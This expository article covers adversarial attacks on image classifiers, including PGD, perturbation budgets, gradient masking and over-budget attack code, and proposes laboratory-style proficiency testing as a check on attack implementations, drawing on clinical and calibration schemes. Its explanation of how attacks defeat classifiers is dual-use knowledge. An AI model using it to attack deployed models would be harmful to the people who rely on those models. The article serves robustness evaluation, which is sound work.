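# Proficiency testing between laboratories as a check on adversarial attack code

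## What attack code measures, and what a proficiency test is

An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters an input to a machine-learning model, within stated limits, to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers implement attacks in code and use them to measure a model's robustness by running the code on a set of inputs and reporting how often it succeeds. The result depends on the code as well as the model, so a fault in the code can make the measured robustness too high or too low.

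Clinical and calibration laboratories have the same problem with their instruments, and they routinely use proficiency tests to check for it. An organising body sends the same item to many laboratories, each laboratory measures it independently, and the organiser compares the results with a value it has set according to a rule.

### Adversarial inputs and their limits

The best-known adversarial input is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The pattern changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A person sees the same panda in both images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that the change is less than 1/255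 of the range from black to white. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store the pattern, because 1/255 is the smallest step it can record. A rule that adversarial inputs must be saved as such files would therefore exclude this example, so people who want to compare results have to settle such details first.

An input is adversarial if somebody designed it to cause a mistake. The change need not be faint, as the same paper points out, but it does need some limit. Without one, an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon.

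A perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits how much an attack may change the image. In CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. One kind of budget caps the change to any single value. Another caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, uses 8/255 for the first and 0.5 for the second on CIFAR-10, which are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

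These two budgets allow quite different changes. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 satisfies the first budget, but the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times what the second allows. Shifting one value by 0.5, half the distance from black to white, satisfies the second but is about sixteen times the limit under the first. A robustness figure therefore means little without the kind and size of the budget, and an attack on a defence has to stay within the budget for which the defence's designers claimed robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that if the designers claim robustness up to a Euclidean length of 1.5, an attack under some other limit may be useful research but does not break the defence.

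An attack also has a query budget, a limit on how many times it may run or differentiate the model. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack implementations, sets it at 2,000. The limit is meant more to make comparisons fair than to reflect real attacks. Carlini and colleagues see few plausible situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000.

Researchers then summarise the outcome in one of two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack succeeds within its budget, but papers differ over which inputs to count. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before any attack, and the attack turns 30 of those 90 into errors. Robust accuracy is then 60%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026)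 counts only the images that the model first got right, which gives a success rate of 30 out of 90, or 33%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all the images and counts every wrong answer within the budget, which can include the ten that the model got wrong before the attack, so the rate is 40%. Both rates are correct under their own definitions, but two groups using different definitions could spend a week looking for a bug to explain the difference.

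### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Most attacks on image classifiers descend from one algorithm, projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most people use:

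$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In words:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
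2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction that makes the model's answer worse, and move every value a small step α that way.
3. Project. Any value that now lies more than ε from its value in the original image goes back to the nearest permitted value. (This is the Π in the formula, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes.)
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range for pixels.
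5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8, a step of 2 and a gradient that keeps pointing upwards. The first four steps take the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. Each later step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. A value that started at 250 could reach 258 under the budget alone, but clipping stops it at 255. The panda's pattern came from the same idea, but with a single step the size of the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method.

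The projection in step 3 must be centred on the original image. If a programmer centres it on the current image instead, each step of 2 is well within 8 of the last position, so the projection never changes anything, and after ten steps the pixel value is 120, which is 20 away from where it began. The mistake is easy to make because it has appeared in print. The PGD formula in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) projects around the current image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the formula for an earlier iterative attack clips each separate step to ε, although the accompanying text describes clipping the result. Neither misprint proves anything about the code behind those papers. But anyone who implemented either formula literally, with the usual small steps, would have an attack that can exceed its budget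 without any warning.

### Two ways to get the number wrong

People want to know a model's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no change within the budget fools it, but attack code gives only an upper bound. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers cannot search every permitted change, so they run strong attacks and treat an image as robust if all of them fail. A stronger attack that nobody has yet invented might still succeed. Exact calculation is infeasible for most networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods, which prove that no adversarial input exists near a given image, give a lower bound, often one far below the true value.

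How close the upper bound is to the true value depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then showed how PGD fails. A classifier produces a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If a model's raw scores are very large, the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce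 and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model with this property and divided its raw scores by a constant. This doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but it gave the attack usable gradients and a much more accurate measurement of the model's robustness. Gradient masking is the general name for cases where adversarial inputs exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

A weak attack misses some of the successes possible within the limits, which makes the model look more robust than it is. This error was common. Croce and Hein combined two improved forms of PGD with two other attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and it is used to score the models on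 RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field.

The opposite fault is an over-budget attack, in which the code counts successes that lie outside the stated limits. This makes the model look less robust than it is. It also means that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, since that guarantee holds only if every counted success is genuine.

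Suppose again that a model gets 90 of 100 images right, and that an adversarial input exists within the budget for 40 of those 90. The true robust accuracy is 50%. Four pieces of attack code might report the following results.

| Attack code | Successes within the budget | Counted successes outside it | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 38 | 0 | 52% |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| Over-budget | 38 | 20 | 32% |
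| Weak and over-budget | 15 | 25 | 50% |

The bottom row is the awkward one. That code has both faults and reports exactly the right percentage, because the faults happen to cancel. An organiser who compared only percentages would rank it above the sound code. Comparing results image by image exposes it at once, since 25 of its altered images break the limit. (There is another reason to go below the average. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes, a statement such as "90% robust accuracy" at a budget of 4/255 leaves out which inputs are the easiest to attack.)

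An over-budget attack is also easier to catch than a weak one. Anyone who has the original and altered images can subtract one from the other and check whether the change exceeds ε. But when a weak attack finds no adversarial input, its result looks the same as that of a perfect attack on a robust model. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) made this point about their shared library of attacks in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explaining that without a standard implementation, a good score may reflect either a robust model or a weak attack.

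Carlini and colleagues list many checks that researchers can run on their own attack code. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. A larger budget should never lower the success rate. With a budget of 0.5 on every pixel value, the attack can turn any image plain grey, so the model should do no better than guessing. Code that fails any of these checks has a bug, but code may pass them all and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. It also relies on researchers to look hard for faults in an evaluation that has just produced a favourable result for their own defence.

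### The proficiency test

In a proficiency test, someone outside the laboratory checks its results. ERA's *Proficiency testing*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition from ISO, the international standards body, as "evaluation of participant performance against pre-established criteria by means of interlaboratory comparisons". The provider, which runs the scheme, sends every participant the same test item, or portions of it so alike that the differences do not matter. The participants measure it independently and send in their results without knowing the answer. The provider has an assigned value, which it treats as correct. That value may come from knowledge of how the provider made the item, or from a consensus computed from the participants' own results. A formula converts the difference between each participant's result and the assigned value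 into a score. A laboratory with a bad score looks for the cause and corrects it, and the next round gives some indication of whether the correction worked.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the standard for proficiency testing providers, uses "laboratory" for any organisation that provides information about items based on experimental observation. A research group that attacks a model and reports a percentage fits that description.

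Machine learning already has several checks that resemble a proficiency test. In a replication, a second team repeats a study to see whether the finding holds, but if the two teams disagree, there is no value fixed in advance to show which one erred. Replication is also scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, one re-evaluated earlier defences. A shared benchmark such as RobustBench holds the attack constant and compares models, whereas a proficiency test for attack code would hold the model constant and compare attacks. Peer reviewers judge a written account of a measurement, which may not reveal a coding error such as a projection centred on the wrong image. Accreditation formally recognises that a laboratory is competent at a certain kind of work. It covers staff, equipment and record-keeping, and a proficiency test can supply part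 of the evidence.

Proficiency testing is hardest to distinguish from a method trial, in which several laboratories try out a measurement procedure to learn how good it is. ISO/IEC does not usually count this as proficiency testing, because the organiser has to know beforehand that the laboratories are competent. Otherwise a poor result could be the fault of either the laboratory or the method. With attack code, the two are hard to separate. A group may choose an excellent algorithm and run a bad copy of it, and Cinà and colleagues report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code. It is probably most sensible to test the code as a particular group runs it, including the settings, since that produces the published number.

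Whether a proficiency testing scheme could screen attack code before anyone relies on its results depends largely on whether the assigned value is correct. The maker of a blood sample can add a known quantity of a substance to it, but for most networks nobody can compute the true robust accuracy. Using the participants' consensus instead would give the wrong value if they all ran the same weak attack.

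## Clinical laboratories: samples of known content sent to every laboratory

In 1946 pathologists in Pennsylvania set out to learn whether clinical laboratories could measure common substances correctly. W. P. Belk and F. William Sunderman sent the same samples to each laboratory, compared the answers with the samples' known contents, and published the results in 1947. According to Eckfeldt, in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, the survey covered 59 laboratories, 24 samples and seven quantities. A later review, *External quality control in laboratory medicine*, reports about 60 laboratories and nine substances dissolved in water.

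According to the review, on average about 35% of the answers were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and another 15% were gross errors. Doxiadis and Lehmann (2024), in *External proficiency testing exercises*, report that 35 of 72 results were unsatisfactory for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and 43 of 103 for glucose. These were routine measurements, and a laboratory working alone had little chance of noticing that its results were wrong.

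A national survey followed in 1949. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* describes solutions of glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol, each at two concentrations, that were sent to 650 laboratories. About 500 replied. Their results varied so much that the College's governors delayed publication until they could offer laboratories some way to improve. The governors also feared that the figures would be used against pathologists. In 1951 the College began to supply standard solutions that laboratories could use to check their methods, and its occasional surveys grew into a regular scheme. Eckfeldt reports that more than 25,000 laboratories were taking part by 2001.

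### One sample through the US scheme

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require US laboratories that perform tests of moderate or high complexity to take part in proficiency testing. Laboratories that run only the simplest tests are exempt. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, enforces the law. The current rules are in its *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), according to which about 36,000 laboratories had to enrol in an approved scheme as of January 2020.

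To make samples for a test such as glucose, a manufacturer pools serum or plasma, the liquid part of blood, from many donors. It adjusts the concentrations of the substances to be measured and fills thousands of vials, sometimes freeze-drying the contents so that they keep. A commercial firm may make and ship the vials, but only a non-profit organisation or a government body, or an agent for one, may choose the target values and grade the results. The provider sends at least five samples for each substance per round, in at least three rounds a year at roughly equal intervals. The samples must cover the range of concentrations that doctors expect in patients. The laboratory tests them as it would patients' samples and sends in its answers, which the provider may not change.

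The provider then needs an assigned value, which the CLIA rules call the target value. If the laboratory belongs to a peer group of at least ten, CMS allows three ways of setting it. (A peer group is a set of laboratories that use similar instruments, methods or reagents.)

1. The provider can take the mean of all participants' results, after removing any that lie more than three standard deviations from the original mean.
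2. It can use a value from a reference method, a highly accurate procedure that is usually too slow or costly for everyday work.
3. If no reference method exists, it can take the mean of the peer group alone.

For smaller peer groups, the provider normally uses the mean of all participants. The first and third options are consensus values, so with either one a provider can grade thousands of laboratories without independently knowing what is in the vial.

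A result passes if it is close enough to the target. CLIA sets a fixed limit for each substance, and where a limit has two parts, the wider one applies. Calibration laboratories more often use z-scores or scores based on uncertainty. The 2022 CMS rule tightened many of the CLIA limits, and providers have applied the new ones since January 2025. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the older limits, which are easy to mistake for the current ones.

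| Substance | Old limit | Limit now in force | Example target | Results that pass now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | ±10% or ±6 mg/dL | ±8% or ±6 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL | 92 to 108 |
| Creatinine | ±15% or ±0.3 mg/dL | ±10% or ±0.2 mg/dL | 1.0 mg/dL | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Potassium | ±0.5 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L | 4.0 mmol/L | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| Haemoglobin A1c | none | ±8% | 6.5% | 5.98 to 7.02 |

The last row shows how far off a passing laboratory's results can be. Haemoglobin A1c reflects a person's average blood sugar over recent months, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. Two laboratories could test the same person and both pass, even if one result was well below the threshold and the other well above it. The College of American Pathologists grades this test twice, once at CLIA's limit of ±8% and once at its own stricter limit of ±6%.

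The score for a round is the percentage of acceptable answers. The usual pass mark is 80%, so a laboratory may get one of five glucose samples wrong but not two. CMS requires 100% for a few tests, including the test for unexpected antibodies, which can make a blood transfusion dangerous.

Some tests ask for a name instead of a number, such as which bacterium is in the sample. The correct answer is the one given by at least 80% of participants, or by at least 80% of a panel of ten or more referee laboratories. The provider must try both methods before leaving a sample ungraded. Laboratories also lose marks for reporting things that aren't there. If a sample contains one reportable organism and a laboratory reports it along with one that is absent, the laboratory scores 50% for that sample. In parasitology, some samples must contain no parasites. The provider can therefore catch laboratories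 that report organisms that are absent as well as those that miss organisms that are present. A test of attack code would similarly have to catch both weak attacks and attacks that exceed their budget.

A single bad round has limited consequences. Performance becomes "unsuccessful" when a laboratory fails the same test in two consecutive rounds or in two out of three, according to the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Standard; Routine chemistry*. The laboratory may then have to stop running that test for patients. Washington State has its own programme, and its Department of Health's *Medical Test Sites* lists alternatives to stopping, such as staff training, technical help, or a special study on ten or more patients' specimens from the reference laboratory. A laboratory that chooses to stop can apply to resume after two good rounds.

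With only five samples a round, the scheme is much better at detecting a steady error than an occasional one. Suppose each of a laboratory's glucose results has a one-in-five chance of falling outside the limits. The laboratory would still pass 74% of its rounds, and would have only about a 17% chance of failing at least two of the three rounds in a year. A laboratory whose instrument reads 15% too high would get almost every sample wrong and fail immediately.

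### When the sample itself misleads

All of this assumes that the sample in the vial behaves in the instrument as a patient's blood would. Processing can destroy this property, called commutability. Freeze-drying and additives change the matrix (everything in the sample other than the substance of interest), and only some instruments are sensitive to the change.

New York State's laboratory programme tested this by sending its participants three kinds of sample in a single round: liquid serum from normally clotted blood, liquid serum made from plasma, and commercial freeze-dried serum made from plasma. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) reports that the spread between laboratories for HDL cholesterol (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 11.4% on the clotted-blood serum, 28.7% on the liquid serum made from plasma and 52.1% on the freeze-dried serum. A provider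 that had sent only the freeze-dried serum would have concluded that laboratories could barely measure HDL cholesterol.

Results for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, were more misleading. On liquid serum they formed a single peak around 149 units per litre, with a spread of 11.2%. On freeze-dried serum, with the same analytical methods, they appeared to form two peaks and the spread was 33.1%. The sample caused the split, but anyone who saw only the freeze-dried results would think that the laboratories had divided into two groups and that at least one group was wrong.

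The spread for creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, rose from 10.4% on liquid serum to 44.9% on freeze-dried serum, while the spread stayed at 6.9% for glucose and 2.0% for sodium. Technicians adding the wrong amount of water to the powder would not explain this, because that would have diluted everything in the vial. Commutability has to be checked separately for each measurement, because a sample that works for sodium can be useless for creatinine.

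A bad sample can also do harm after the round ends. Suppose an instrument reads 2% too high on patients' blood but 10% too high on the circulated sample, because of how the manufacturer processed the sample. The laboratory fails, recalibrates the instrument until the sample reads correctly, and passes the next round. Its patients' results are now about 7% too low. The numbers are invented, but Eckfeldt reports that laboratories did make patients' results less accurate by adjusting their instruments to suit the College's samples.

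In 1994 the College tried to separate calibration errors from errors caused by a sample's matrix. It sent frozen fresh serum, which behaves much more like a patient's sample, to 700 laboratories that used 14 methods. The laboratories measured eleven substances in the serum and in ten of the ordinary test samples. The error on fresh serum showed how well each method was calibrated, and any further error on an ordinary sample came from its matrix. The study cost about $150,000, and its results applied only to the freeze-dried material then in use. In 1998 the College changed to a liquid product, so the measured corrections no longer helped.

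### Peer groups and the fight over target values

Comparing laboratories only within their peer group avoids the problem, because an odd sample should shift the results of similar instruments by similar amounts. But it hides any error that the whole group shares. If every instrument of a certain make reads glucose 12% too high, a laboratory that uses one will get results close to its group's mean and pass. Eckfeldt quotes a 1992 complaint by Tietz, Rodgerson and Laessig that peer grouping in effect endorses inaccurate methods and the laboratories that use them. Rej adds that the criteria for forming the groups are vague, so different providers may group the same laboratories differently.

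Around 1993 the College began to grade glucose against a single target for all laboratories. A marketing executive at one large instrument maker thought this was unfair to the company's method and urged all its US customers to leave the College's scheme. The College's president wrote to the company's chief executive to propose a more constructive approach, but by about 1998 the College had moved most of the regulated tests to peer-group targets.

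Around 2000 the College's chemistry committee tried a compromise in which each laboratory received two grades. The first compared its results with those of its peer group and went to the regulators. The second compared them with a reference method and was meant only to inform the laboratory. Some regulators began to penalise laboratories for poor second grades as well, and most of the College's committees dropped the second grade in early 2002.

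Commercial pressure played some part in this, but most of the committee members also had a scientific objection, according to Eckfeldt. They thought that comparing a laboratory's result with the reference value for a processed sample was often a poor test of its accuracy on patients' blood, so failing a laboratory on that basis would be unfair. They were right about the samples that Rej describes, but peer grouping does not reveal when the method really is at fault.

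### Why laboratories may not get help

A proficiency test is meant to measure how a particular laboratory performs in its routine work. If the laboratory sends its sample to a better laboratory, the score measures the better laboratory's performance instead. If two laboratories compare answers before the deadline, their results are no longer independent, and where the target is a consensus value, their agreement also shifts the target towards their answer.

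CMS therefore forbids laboratories from discussing results with each other until after the deadline. MedTraining's *Proficiency Testing Attestation*, a form for laboratory staff, states that this ban also applies between different sites of the same organisation. Laboratories also may not send a sample elsewhere for any analysis that they are certified to do themselves. A laboratory that receives a sample from another must report it to CMS.

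Staff must also test the samples in the same way as patients' specimens, so they cannot run a sample five times and report the average unless they do that for patients too. The analyst and the laboratory's director sign a statement that they complied, and the laboratory keeps it for at least two years, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Condition*.

The requirement to treat test samples like patient specimens can conflict with the ban on referring them to another laboratory. Some laboratories routinely send a patient's specimen to a second laboratory to confirm a positive result, so treating a test sample the same way would mean sending it out. In its guidelines for inspectors, CMS (2015) says the ban still applies, so the laboratory does only its own part of the work.

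Inspectors treat any allegation of referral or collusion as a formal complaint and investigate it. Much of the evidence is paperwork. In a 1999 case described in a Department of Health and Human Services appeals decision, CMS imposed sanctions on a laboratory after finding that it had either sent its samples to another laboratory or worked on them with one. The laboratory denied this and said CMS had misunderstood how it dated its worksheets.

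Under the 1988 law, a laboratory that intentionally sent a proficiency testing sample to another laboratory for analysis lost its certificate for at least a year, which could force it to close. In December 2012 Congress passed the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act, which allowed CMS to impose lighter penalties.

### Announced and disguised samples

The signed statement is reliable only if the people who sign it are honest. A more direct check is to disguise test samples as ordinary patients' specimens and see whether the laboratory does as well on them as on samples it knows are tests.

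Around 1980, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, sent laboratories carefully checked samples through the same routes as patients' specimens. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded that good results on mailed, announced samples do not necessarily mean good results on routine specimens. They also found disguised surveys difficult to run, since the organisers need the cooperation of the clinics that submit specimens.

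The best-known study of this kind is *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985). The CDC arranged for methadone treatment centres to submit urine samples of known content as if they had come from patients. The 13 laboratories tested served 262 such centres. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates, from 19% to 100% on those containing amphetamines, and from 0% to 100% on those containing cocaine. Laboratories also produced false positives, with error rates as high as 66% on samples without methadone.

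Announced tests gave much better results at about the same time. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% among some 350 laboratories in one voluntary scheme for drug testing, and 94.9% among 465 in the College's. Special treatment can't explain the whole difference. Laboratories that volunteer for a scheme may be better than average, and the newspaper estimated that only about half of drug-screening laboratories had enrolled. The CDC's 13 laboratories were also a small group with one kind of customer. A cleaner design sends both open and disguised samples to the same laboratories. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) did this with fifty commercial laboratories in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*. They added drugs to some samples of drug-free urine, at levels typical of casual use, and left the rest as blanks.

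Rej reports a smaller gap in New York, in measurements of the acidity and dissolved gases of blood. Each laboratory received four sets of three vials by scheduled post and one set from an inspector who arrived unannounced. Preparation should help with these measurements, because staff who expect a test can recalibrate the instrument or replace its electrodes. The average score was 91.6% on the posted vials and 87.6% on the inspector's. The difference was statistically significant but only four points, and laboratories that did well on the posted vials tended to do well on the inspector's. However, the staff knew that the inspector's vials were a test and only lacked time to prepare.

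New York's inspectors also checked laboratories without using artificial samples. They collected leftover portions of two patients' samples that each laboratory had already analysed and reported, and had a state laboratory measure them again by a reference method. More than 200 laboratories took part. For theophylline, an asthma drug whose blood level doctors have to monitor, every laboratory rated substandard in the proficiency test was also substandard on patients' samples. Of the laboratories that passed the test, 94% were adequate on patients' samples.

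The laboratories also did no worse on patients' cholesterol specimens than on the proficiency test. About 88% of patients' results fell within 10% of the reference value, compared with roughly 85% in the test. Errors still put 13 specimens (4.4%) in too low a category of heart risk and 7 (2.4%) in too high a category.

The New York audits deserve a good deal of weight because they used real specimens and the results that doctors had received. But cholesterol and theophylline are favourable cases because, as Rej points out, both are stable in storage and have good reference methods. A proficiency test probably predicts ordinary work well where the analysis is mostly automated, and less well where the result depends on how much care the staff take. That would fit the drug-testing results, though none of these studies tested the explanation.

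### Do laboratories perform for the test?

Critics say, with a fair amount of evidence, that proficiency testing measures a laboratory's best work rather than its routine work. Rej cites a survey of laboratory staff which suggested that laboratories commonly gave test samples some special treatment in the 1980s, and other work showing that such treatment can improve scores. Test samples also skip many of the steps at which errors occur with patients' specimens. Nobody has to draw the blood, and staff often enter the result on a special form instead of in the usual reporting system. In Rej's view, only the analysis and the calculation of the result are nearly the same for both.

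Defenders reply that special treatment does not always help. Rej, drawing on two decades of reviewing test records and inspections, writes that it sometimes makes results worse because staff depart from the routine they know. Defenders also argue that testing improves laboratories' work as well as measuring it. When New York introduced tests for the reproductive hormones lutropin and follitropin, the average score for lutropin rose from 80.1% in the first round to 91.4% four months later, and the number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6. For follitropin, the average rose from 85.3% to 96.6%, and failures fell from 10 to 1.

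Part of that improvement came from laboratories that stopped performing the test, which is good for patients but doesn't show that any laboratory got better at measuring. Doxiadis and Lehmann cite a larger rise in reliability among European laboratories that match organ donors with recipients, from 40% in 1977 to 91% in 1981. Neither case had a comparison group, so better instruments may account for some of the gain.

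When most laboratories get perfect scores, a proficiency test can still identify a very bad laboratory, but it can barely distinguish an adequate one from an excellent one. In one New York scheme for blood counts, 78% of about 600 laboratories scored 100%, and only two fell below the pass mark of 80%.

The objection is strongest for laboratories that pass, because a pass shows only what a laboratory can do when it knows it is being checked. A laboratory that fails while trying its hardest almost certainly has a problem, provided that the sample is commutable and the target value is right. New York's audits of patients' specimens come closer to showing how a laboratory performs routinely, but they require an inspector to collect the samples, a freezer below −60°C to store them and a second laboratory with a reference method.

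## Calibration laboratories and metrology institutes: scoring against a reference value

The US medical scheme accepts any glucose result within 8% of the target, no matter how precise the laboratory thinks its instruments are. Calibration laboratories, which check weights, thermometers and other instruments against standards, also state how uncertain each result is, so a proficiency test can check the stated uncertainty as well as the result.

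Two international standards describe how to run such a test. ISO 13528 covers the statistics, and ISO (2022) calls its current third edition a minor revision of the 2015 one. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the provider's duties. Accreditation bodies had until 31 May 2026 to move providers to its 2023 edition, according to *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies.

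ISO/IEC sets requirements for the provider's impartiality and confidentiality, the design of each round, the assigned value, the checks on test items, the instructions to participants, and the handling of complaints and appeals. It also requires the provider to have access to statistical expertise. ISO adds that the provider must explain its calculations to participants, state any limits on interpreting the scores, and validate its software.

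### Three scores

All three of the usual scores start from the difference between a participant's result x and the assigned value X. They differ in what they divide it by:

$$z=\frac{x-X}{\sigma}\qquad \zeta=\frac{x-X}{\sqrt{u_{lab}^{2}+u_{ref}^{2}}}\qquad E_n=\frac{x-X}{\sqrt{U_{lab}^{2}+U_{ref}^{2}}}$$

In the z-score, σ is the spread the provider expects among results from competent laboratories. By convention, a z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning that the laboratory should look for a cause, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for corrective action. If a competent laboratory's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, chance will put about one result in 22 beyond 2, but only about one in 370 beyond 3.

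ISO recommends choosing σ independently of the participants' results. If the provider used the spread of the round's results, a round in which everybody measured badly would produce loose limits. The *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024) of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lets the coordinator set σ from experience or from a formula that depends on the concentration. The formula sets σ at about 16% of the concentration at one part per million, and about 3% when the substance makes up a tenth of the sample.

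The zeta score (ζ) replaces σ with the standard uncertainties, u, of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. A standard uncertainty is roughly one standard deviation of the likely error. E_n uses expanded uncertainties, U, which are usually twice as large, so that the true value should lie within U of the result about 95% of the time. With that factor of two, E_n is half of zeta. A laboratory passes if its E_n lies between −1 and 1, which is the same as a zeta score between −2 and 2.

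Suppose a provider circulates a steel weight that is 2.0 mg heavier than 1 kg, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mg, and sets σ at 0.5 mg. Four laboratories report how far the weight exceeds 1 kg.

| Laboratory | Result | Standard uncertainty | z | ζ | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 mg | 0.2 mg | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 2.6 mg | 0.1 mg | 1.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| C | 3.3 mg | 0.8 mg | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
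| D | 0.2 mg | 0.3 mg | −3.6 | −5.7 | −2.8 |

Laboratory B's deviation is 0.6 mg. Dividing it by 0.5 gives a z-score of 1.2, dividing it by √(0.1² + 0.1²) gives a zeta score of 4.2, and dividing it by √(0.2² + 0.2²) gives an E_n of 2.1. The result is close enough for the provider's purpose, but B claims far more precision than it has.

Laboratory C, by contrast, has a poor result but passes on zeta and E_n because it reports a large uncertainty. A provider that used only those two scores would be too lenient with laboratories like C. The International Measurement Evaluation Programme (IMEP), run by the European Commission's research centre, guards against this by setting limits on the uncertainty. *IMEP Interlaboratory Comparisons* (Baer, van Nevel and colleagues, 2009) explains that a laboratory has probably underestimated its uncertainty if it claims less than the reference laboratory does,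 and should try to reduce its uncertainty if it exceeds σ. C's uncertainty of 0.8 mg exceeds σ.

A research group that reports a robust accuracy with no uncertainty attached could receive only a z-score.

### Where the assigned value comes from

A provider can make the test item by formulation, which means adding a weighed amount of a pure substance to a material that contains none of it or a known quantity. This is usually the most convenient way to get an accurate value, because a good balance can measure the added amount very precisely. The provider can also circulate a certified reference material and use the value on the certificate.

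If neither is possible, the provider can pay a reference laboratory to measure the item by a better method than the participants use. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, this approach probably comes closest to the true value but may be very expensive. The provider can also combine the results of several expert laboratories.

The remaining choice is a consensus of the participants' own results. The Australian scheme uses this only when no other option is practical and there are at least six results. The consensus value has no link to any outside reference, even though the provider reports it in ordinary units.

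### Robust averaging, step by step

An ordinary mean is a poor consensus value because one bad result can shift it far. Providers therefore often use a robust average, which limits the influence of extreme results. A common version is Algorithm A from ISO 13528. The New York State Department of Health (2026) used this algorithm to set target values in a test for trace elements, citing the standard's 2005 edition.

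The Australian manual includes a round in which 21 laboratories measured the percentage of methamphetamine in a sample. Most of their results lay between 54% and 61%, but three laboratories reported 45.9%, 71.2% and 100%. Algorithm A handles them as follows:

1. Take the median of the results, 57.2, as a first estimate of the average.
2. Find how far each result lies from the median. The median of those distances is 1.8. Multiply it by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get a spread of 2.67.
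3. Set limits at 1.5 times the spread on either side of the average, which gives 53.2 and 61.2.
4. Move every result outside the limits to the nearest limit. Here 45.9 becomes 53.2, and both 71.2 and 100 become 61.2.
5. Take the mean of the adjusted results, 57.4. Multiply their standard deviation by 1.134, to make up for the spread lost in step 4, which gives 2.66.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the new average and spread until neither changes noticeably.

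The robust average settles at 57.4%, the value in the manual, whereas the ordinary mean is 59.4%. If the laboratory that reported 100 had mistyped it as 1,000, the ordinary mean would have risen to 102%, but the robust average would not have changed.

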